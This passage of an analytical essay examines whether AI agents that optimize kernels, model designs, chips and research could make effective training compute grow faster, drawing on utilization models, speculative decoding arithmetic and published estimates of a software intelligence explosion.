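Tuning even faster would gain very little. If agents finished on the day the chip arrived, average utilization would be 70%, only 1% higher than if they took a month. They could also raise the final level above 70%, but utilization can't exceed 100%.

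The 22% is probably too high for whole training jobs. The model's reset doubles a job's running time, but attention is an extreme case, and a complete job with slow attention code could be sped up by an estimated factor of only about 1.21. With a reset of that size, the advantage falls to 7%. Developers also install chips gradually, so few are in use during the first months, when the code is worst. If the number of installed chips rises steadily from zero over the two years, the original 22% becomes 10%.

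Faster chip releases would increase the agents' advantage. If a new chip came out every year and people still needed 18 months to tune for it, they would reach only 58% before the next one arrived. They would average 47%, while agents would average 69%, which is 1.47 times as high. Effective compute would grow faster with agents than without them while the industry moved from two-year to one-year generations. Once the new schedule had settled, the growth rates would be equal again.

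### When utilization would otherwise keep falling

The reset model assumes that people eventually reach 70% utilization on every chip. But chips, clusters and models could become harder to program with each generation, so that the utilization people eventually reach keeps falling.

Suppose peak speed grows by a factor of 2.5 each generation. Suppose also that utilization with hand-tuned code starts at 40% and falls by a fifth each generation, while agents keep it steady. Useful speed then doubles each generation with hand-tuned code (2.5 × 0.8) and grows by a factor of 2.5 with agents.

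| Generation | Utilization with people | Useful speed with people | Useful speed with agents | Advantage of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 32% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 26% | 4.0 | 6.3 | 56% |
| 4 | 20% | 8.0 | 15.6 | 95% |

Agents make effective compute grow faster by keeping utilization from falling. This multiplies growth by 1.25 per generation, or about 1.12 per year. If frontier training compute would have grown by a factor of 5 a year with falling utilization, it would grow by a factor of about 5.6 a year with steady utilization.

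The extra growth lasts only as long as the decline would have lasted without the agents. Buyers get much less from a chip with 2.5 times the arithmetic if their jobs run only twice as fast, so chip makers have a reason to devote more of the design to memory and links. Nvidia made this kind of correction when it doubled the speed of exponentials on the B300. If hardware changes or better programming tools would have stopped the decline after three generations anyway, the agents' advantage would stop growing at 95% and become a level effect.

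Agents can also prevent a decline in utilization only when software is the cause. If arithmetic gets faster and memory and networks don't keep up, the highest achievable utilization falls, and no kernel can restore it. For memory on the chip's own board, the number of operations per byte needed to reach peak speed nearly doubled from the A100 to the H100, reaching 295, but fell slightly to about 281 on the B200.

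### Has utilization been falling?

The longest record of utilization shows no decline. Epoch AI had utilization figures for only 22 of the models in its study of training compute. Utilization in those models grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2, which would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main analysis because the sample was so small.

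Those gains came mostly from human engineers, so agents would have to beat 10% a year to add to growth. But people can't keep up that pace forever, because a job that starts at 40% and gains 10% a year would reach 100% in under ten years, and practical limits would stop it well before that.

More recent runs suggest the opposite. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilization of 21%, about half of Llama 3's. That drop is much larger than a fifth, but Llama 3 was dense and Beam is sparse. Beam ran on a newer chip than DeepSeek-V3, which is also sparse, but its utilization was 40% lower. That comparison is imperfect too, because DeepSeek used a third as many GPUs and did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits.

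Many outside estimates can't settle the question because they assume a value for utilization. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), for example, assumed 40% utilization for every run when calculating the cluster size each needed.

A good test would run the same model, in the same number format, on several successive chips. Agents would tune one copy of the code and human engineers another, and both would report utilization at fixed times after each chip's launch. The ratio of the two utilization figures would stay the same across generations if automation has a level effect, and grow if it has a growth effect. After the first change of chip, the two illustrative models above predict almost the same advantage, 22% and 25%. After three changes they predict 22% and 95%, but three changes would take six years at two years per chip.

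Operators could look for a decline across whole fleets much sooner. Pedersen and colleagues built a measure of utilization from two hardware counters, one for how busy the matrix units are and one for clock speed. It works across GPU generations and number formats without changes to the training software. In controlled tests, it came within 2 percentage points of MFU after a correction for padding. Across the 608 H100 jobs mentioned earlier, its correlation with reported MFU was 0.78, lowered partly by the miscounted operations. A steady fall in this measure would suggest that utilization is declining, but operators would still need the human-tuned copy to tell how much decline agents had prevented.

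The evidence for gains beyond peak speed is more encouraging in serving. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to serve AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of peak speed could therefore serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Better memory and faster links on new chips may explain much of this, since agents work with long texts and decoding depends on memory. One year of data isn't enough to tell whether the gain will recur.

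### Is AlphaEvolve's 1% a fair comparison?

AlphaEvolve's 1% cut came from an early system improving one kernel, so it is weak evidence of how much agents could save across a whole training run. The 1.33-fold median on official recipes is a better guide to current agents, although those tests used small clusters and setups that nobody had tuned for the specific job. If agents did as well on a frontier run, they would put the developer about two months ahead. That gain is 28 times as large as AlphaEvolve's but still small compared with a year's growth.

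Small gains can also compound. Ten successive 1% cuts multiply speed by 1.106, equivalent to 23 days of growth at 5 times a year. One such cut every week would multiply speed by about 1.69 in a year, so training compute would grow 8.4 times instead of 5. During that year, this would be indistinguishable from a growth effect. But a job that started at 40% utilization would reach 100% after 21 months. To continue, the developer would need new chips or models that lowered utilization again, and would then have to recover that loss as well as make further progress.

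A stronger objection is that software costs far less than chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year. If agents saved 1% of that, the company would gain about $400 million a year, enough to pay 400 engineers $1 million each. Almost any lab should want that saving, but spending on chips is growing so fast that the saving can be worth only a few days of growth.

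That spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together, these imply that training compute grows by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the observed factor of 5.

If spending on chips stopped growing, only the 1.49-fold annual growth would remain. A 1.33-fold speedup would then equal 8.6 months of growth instead of 2.1, and a doubling would equal 21 months. A limit on electric power would have a similar effect. At the rate in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a doubling would equal about two years of growth. Nvidia's flagship chips improved more slowly. Their 16-bit speed per watt rose 2.9-fold from the A100 to the B200 in about four years, or 30% a year.

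This matters even if spending continues. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading labs can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double each year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Labs would also have more reason to look for software gains. Epoch AI suggests that a compute shortage may already push companies to serve their models more efficiently.

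When spending grows more slowly, each software gain is equivalent to more months of compute growth, but this doesn't turn a one-time gain into sustained growth. A recurring gain would supply a larger share of total growth. If agents prevented utilization from falling by a fifth every two years, they would supply about 7% of the growth in training compute, measured in logarithms, when compute grows fivefold a year. With flat spending and compute growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, they would supply 28%.

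## Can automation raise the limit by changing models, chips or research?

Agents can get past the hardware limit of a given workload by changing the workload, and they can help design chips with a higher limit. Either would make effective compute grow faster only if agents kept finding improvements faster than people already do. Faster code could also speed up AI research, so that each improvement helps produce the next. In the latest estimate, this feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

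### Changing the work a model does

The hardware limit holds only for a fixed set of operations. If an agent may change the model too, and arithmetic is what limits the job, then

maximum speedup = (1 / u) × (operations before / operations after)

where u is the utilization before the change. If a new design reaches the same quality with half the operations, the bound for a job at 40% utilization rises from 2.5 to 5.

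Sparse attention is one way to reduce the arithmetic a model needs. In a text of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention relates each token to an average of 64,000 earlier ones. Limiting this to 2,048 tokens cuts attention's arithmetic by a factor of about 31. If attention accounted for 80% of the model's operations, the total would fall by a factor of 4.4. The real saving is smaller because selecting the tokens also takes computation. Quality suffers if the selection leaves out tokens that matter.

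The pattern also has to suit the chip, which multiplies matrices in blocks. If the 2,048 tokens are scattered evenly through the text, nearly every block of 128 contains a few of them. The chip must then process almost every block or spend time gathering the scattered numbers from memory. Choosing 16 whole blocks of 128 avoids this. An agent can look for such a pattern only if it can change the model as well as the kernel. Reflection did this kind of co-design by hand when it chose smaller attention heads for Beam because more kernels supported them.

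Mixture-of-experts layers reduce computation by using only part of the model for each token. Beam's 21-fold saving over a dense model of the same total size overstates the benefit, because the dense model would probably perform better. Based on earlier studies, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the compute saving over a dense model of equal quality at about 2-fold. Lower hardware utilization can cancel that saving until engineers or agents make the mixture-of-experts model run efficiently.

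Speculative decoding, the technique behind OpenAI's draft model, rearranges the work instead of reducing it. If the draft model proposes k tokens and the main model accepts each with probability a, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, each pass yields 3.4 tokens. The chip does about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per finished token, since it also checks proposals that it rejects, but it loads the main model's weights only 0.3 times per token. Whether this helps depends on how busy the server is, because arithmetic limits an H100 once a pass contains more than about 295 tokens. Counting only the main model's weights and arithmetic, the gains would be:

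| Requests in the batch | Tokens checked per pass | Speed relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 160 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 500 | 2.0 |
| 300 | 1,500 | 0.7 |

The server can beat the hardware limit for ordinary decoding by more than a factor of 3 when it handles few requests, but at 300 requests the extra arithmetic makes it slower. RSIBench-Infra's largest speedups also came from changes to how a model decodes. Such gains help training mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate a lot of text.

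### How much past gains depended on scale

Changes to the model can improve efficiency by far more than the few-fold gain left in most kernels. One widely used estimate is that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated the sources of this gain by removing newer components from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed.

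Most components saved less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the Transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements overlapped. An agent that tests its ideas one at a time and multiplies the results could overestimate its total gain in the same way.

Most of the remaining progress seems to have come from two changes that save more compute as training runs get larger. At 2023 scale, replacing LSTMs with early Transformers gave an estimated 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and amount of training text gave another 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The 352-fold estimate is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, so it could be far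 off.

This makes automated search harder. An agent can afford thousands of trials only on small models, where a design that pays off at large scale may look unremarkable or even worse than the old one. Agents may also be unable to use their discoveries without more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case:

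capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further has no effect until the lab gets more compute. A more hopeful possible explanation is that researchers found methods that work best at large scale because compute kept growing. Agents working with a fixed number of chips might instead look for methods that suit smaller runs.

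Growth in training compute can also make a one-time discovery look like sustained growth in efficiency. A sparse Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63% a year, only because developers train it with more compute each year, while its advantage over a dense Transformer stays constant at 2-fold. A claim that agents have raised the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore needs a recent design as its baseline.

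### How far agents get when they may change the model

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements have together made training 33 times as fast. A good part of the gain probably came from reducing the computation required, since faster code alone could have produced that speedup on the same hardware only if the original ran at 3% of the hardware limit or less.

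METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, used the contest to compare people with agents. It estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Two of the most active contributors said most of the work went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and a budget of up to $10,000 each.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but that their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labor fell much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Once it has picked the easy ones, running it for longer achieves little. A more capable model may find improvements that these agents couldn't, so the plateau applies only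 to the models tested. But the plateau suggests that agents can't yet keep finding gains indefinitely, even when they are free to change the model.

### Designing better chips

A faster chip raises the hardware limit for everything that runs on it. AlphaEvolve has made one small contribution to chip design. Google gave it part of the matrix-multiplication unit of a TPU, written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google planned to use it in an upcoming TPU.

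Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the area, power or time saved. They note that the software Google uses later in the design process independently found the same simplification, so the finished chip probably gained little or nothing from AlphaEvolve's version, although finding a simplification earlier can save designers' time. Google has since used AlphaEvolve regularly in TPU design, which suggests that its engineers find it useful but isn't evidence of how much better the chips are.

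Even a large improvement to a circuit would be a one-time gain. To raise the growth rate, agents would have to add a new improvement to every chip generation or shorten the time between generations.

Manufacturing limits how much shorter that time can get. If a new generation takes 24 months and is 2.5 times as fast as the last, speed grows by a factor of 1.58 a year. If design takes 12 of those months and agents cut that to 6, a generation takes 18 months and the yearly factor rises to 1.84. Even instant design would leave 12 months of manufacturing and testing. These numbers are illustrative, and they are optimistic because chips released sooner might not still be 2.5 times as fast. Much of each gain comes from better manufacturing processes and memory, which agents can't speed up just by designing circuits faster.

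The delay also means that, for now, agents have more opportunity to fit models to existing chips than to design chips around models. An agent can rewrite a kernel in hours, and a lab can train a new model in months, but chip designers must commit to a balance of arithmetic, memory and links years before they know which models will run on the chip.

### When faster code speeds up research

Faster code lets a lab run more experiments on the same chips, which could help it find better algorithms. A simple model shows when this leads to lasting acceleration:

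growth rate of A = c × (mR)^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, R is the research input (people, AI researchers and chips for experiments), m is the gain from systems engineering, and c is a constant. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research input increases. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

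Suppose first that R grows at a steady rate because labs hire people and buy chips. Software then settles into growing at λ/β times the rate of R. A one-time rise in m speeds up progress only temporarily, because the lab uses up the easier ideas sooner. Growth in A then returns to its old rate, with A higher by a factor of m^(λ/β). If λ equals β, a 1.33-fold systems gain eventually raises software by a factor of 1.33. Together with the direct gain in training speed, this raises effective compute by a factor of 1.77, which is still a level effect. That figure is generous, because faster code speeds up experiments but not the people who design them.

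The result can change if AI systems do the research. Better software then provides more or better researchers, so R is proportional to A. Writing R = kA gives

growth rate of A = c × (mk)^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows both cases for λ = 0.6, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months without any systems gain.

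| Doubling of A | β = 0.4 | β = 0.4, m = 1.33 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.8, m = 1.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 10.1 | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Second | 10.4 | 8.8 | 13.8 | 11.6 |
| Third | 9.1 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 13.3 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 6.7 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

The systems gain shortens every doubling by 16%, but it doesn't turn the fading case into the accelerating one. That would require m to keep rising along with A, which can't last long because utilization can't exceed 100%.

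### Forethought's estimates

Forethought, a research organization, has published the most detailed attempt to put numbers into a model of this kind. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that AI has fully automated AI research and that the supply of chips stays fixed. With labor L proportional to A and a fixed amount of compute C, the research input is

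R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

Only the labor part grows with A, so the exponent in the growth rate falls from λ − β to λα − β. With middle values of λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the new exponent is 0.05. Progress would accelerate only slightly at first, with each doubling taking about 3% less time than the one before.

They state the same condition using a ratio, r = λα/β, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They first estimate r from data on image recognition, then adjust the estimate several times.

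| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency relative to growth in researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps rest on judgment, and the final value is so close to 1 that changing any of them could change the outcome. For example, leaving out the improvements after pretraining would lower the value to about 0.8, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

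Eth and Davidson (2025) reach a similar view in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort. They also cite a study of algorithms in general, which found that nearly half of all algorithm classes had barely improved on large problems over several decades. If AI software came to resemble those classes, the feedback would be much weaker.

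Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. They expect this to speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. In about 60% of runs, AI advances at least as much in one year as it would in three years at recent rates, and in about 20% at least as much as it would in ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

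Doubling the initial speed halves the time the whole path takes and doubles its fastest pace. As with m in the simpler model, a systems gain reduces the time needed but doesn't determine whether progress accelerates.

Software has a limit in this model too, but it is much further away than the limit for kernels. Davidson and Houlden estimate that people learn with about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, and they suppose that the first fully automated AI researcher needs 10^28 for training. Matching human learning would cut that training compute by a factor of 10,000. After adding possible gains from better data and learning methods, they put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. By comparison, a training job at 20% utilization is only 0.7 orders of magnitude below its hardware limit.

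They admit that this range involves a lot of guesswork. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one sixth of the distance to the limit, or about two of the eleven orders of magnitude in their middle estimate. Progress then slows, even though most of the theoretical improvement remains.

### Can research labor replace compute?

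Forethought's result depends on how well a lab can substitute thinking for experiments. If progress requires both, a huge number of AI researchers would end up waiting for chips. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

research speed = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is compute and L is research labor, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, unlimited labor can raise the speed only to 2^(−1/ρ). Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate for US manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Research could then become at most about 6 times as fast, however many AI researchers the lab ran.

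Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They typically cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while automated research might raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And AI researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and work with smaller models, which has no close parallel in manufacturing.

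Forethought's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, research could become 32 times as fast, and at −0.1, about 1,000 times as fast. A shortage of compute would therefore matter only late in the process. Even so, Forethought gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

Systems engineering matters most if the skeptics are right, because when labor is abundant and compute is scarce, code that runs experiments 1.33 times as fast has the same effect as 1.33 times as many chips. That speedup would raise the maximum speed in the manufacturing example from about 5.7 to 7.5. But there would still be a maximum, because m is bounded.

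Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion when compute is fixed. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the notation above:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for accelerating growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 (good substitutes) | λ > β |
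| Exactly 1 | λα > β |
| Below 1 (poor substitutes) | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible, because growth would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers.

They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by looking at how the labs changed their ratio of compute to staff as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The basic version gives 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute. The other version, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

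The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each lab's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimates of σ would be the same for any constant ratio, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time.

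In the version with large experiments, the number of experiments a lab can run depends on research compute divided by the compute in a leading training run. If faster code speeds up both the experiments and the training run, and the lab uses the gain to train a larger model, it can't run any more experiments at the new scale. Forethought objects that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over ten years without slowing algorithmic progress, which suggests that researchers can learn a lot from smaller ones.

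### Is the feedback strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects into one condition. Growth sustains itself if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last factor at 6.5. The middle factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

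The best available figure is lower, at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was unclear. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09 per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

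Different inputs could easily change this conclusion. Epoch AI's newer guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But technical workers in one survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be just 4% per point.

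The 9% is also an average. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came in the last 4 points, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Two of the paper's economists call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

Better serving code could strengthen the feedback by letting a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate loop, which could push research into self-sustaining growth even if the main loop is too weak. But the NanoGPT results suggest that this loop is currently weak, because spending more on agents soon stopped producing improvements.

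Revenue creates another feedback loop, because more capable models earn more money, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but have not yet estimated its strength.

Progress in kernels could cause a temporary spurt in growth. Agents improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the result with little compute, so they improve faster at writing kernels than at designing new architectures. But kernels have little room for improvement, and by Amdahl's law the rest of the job limits how much the whole job can speed up. Growth would pick up while agents improved the kernels, then slow again unless they also learned to improve the rest.
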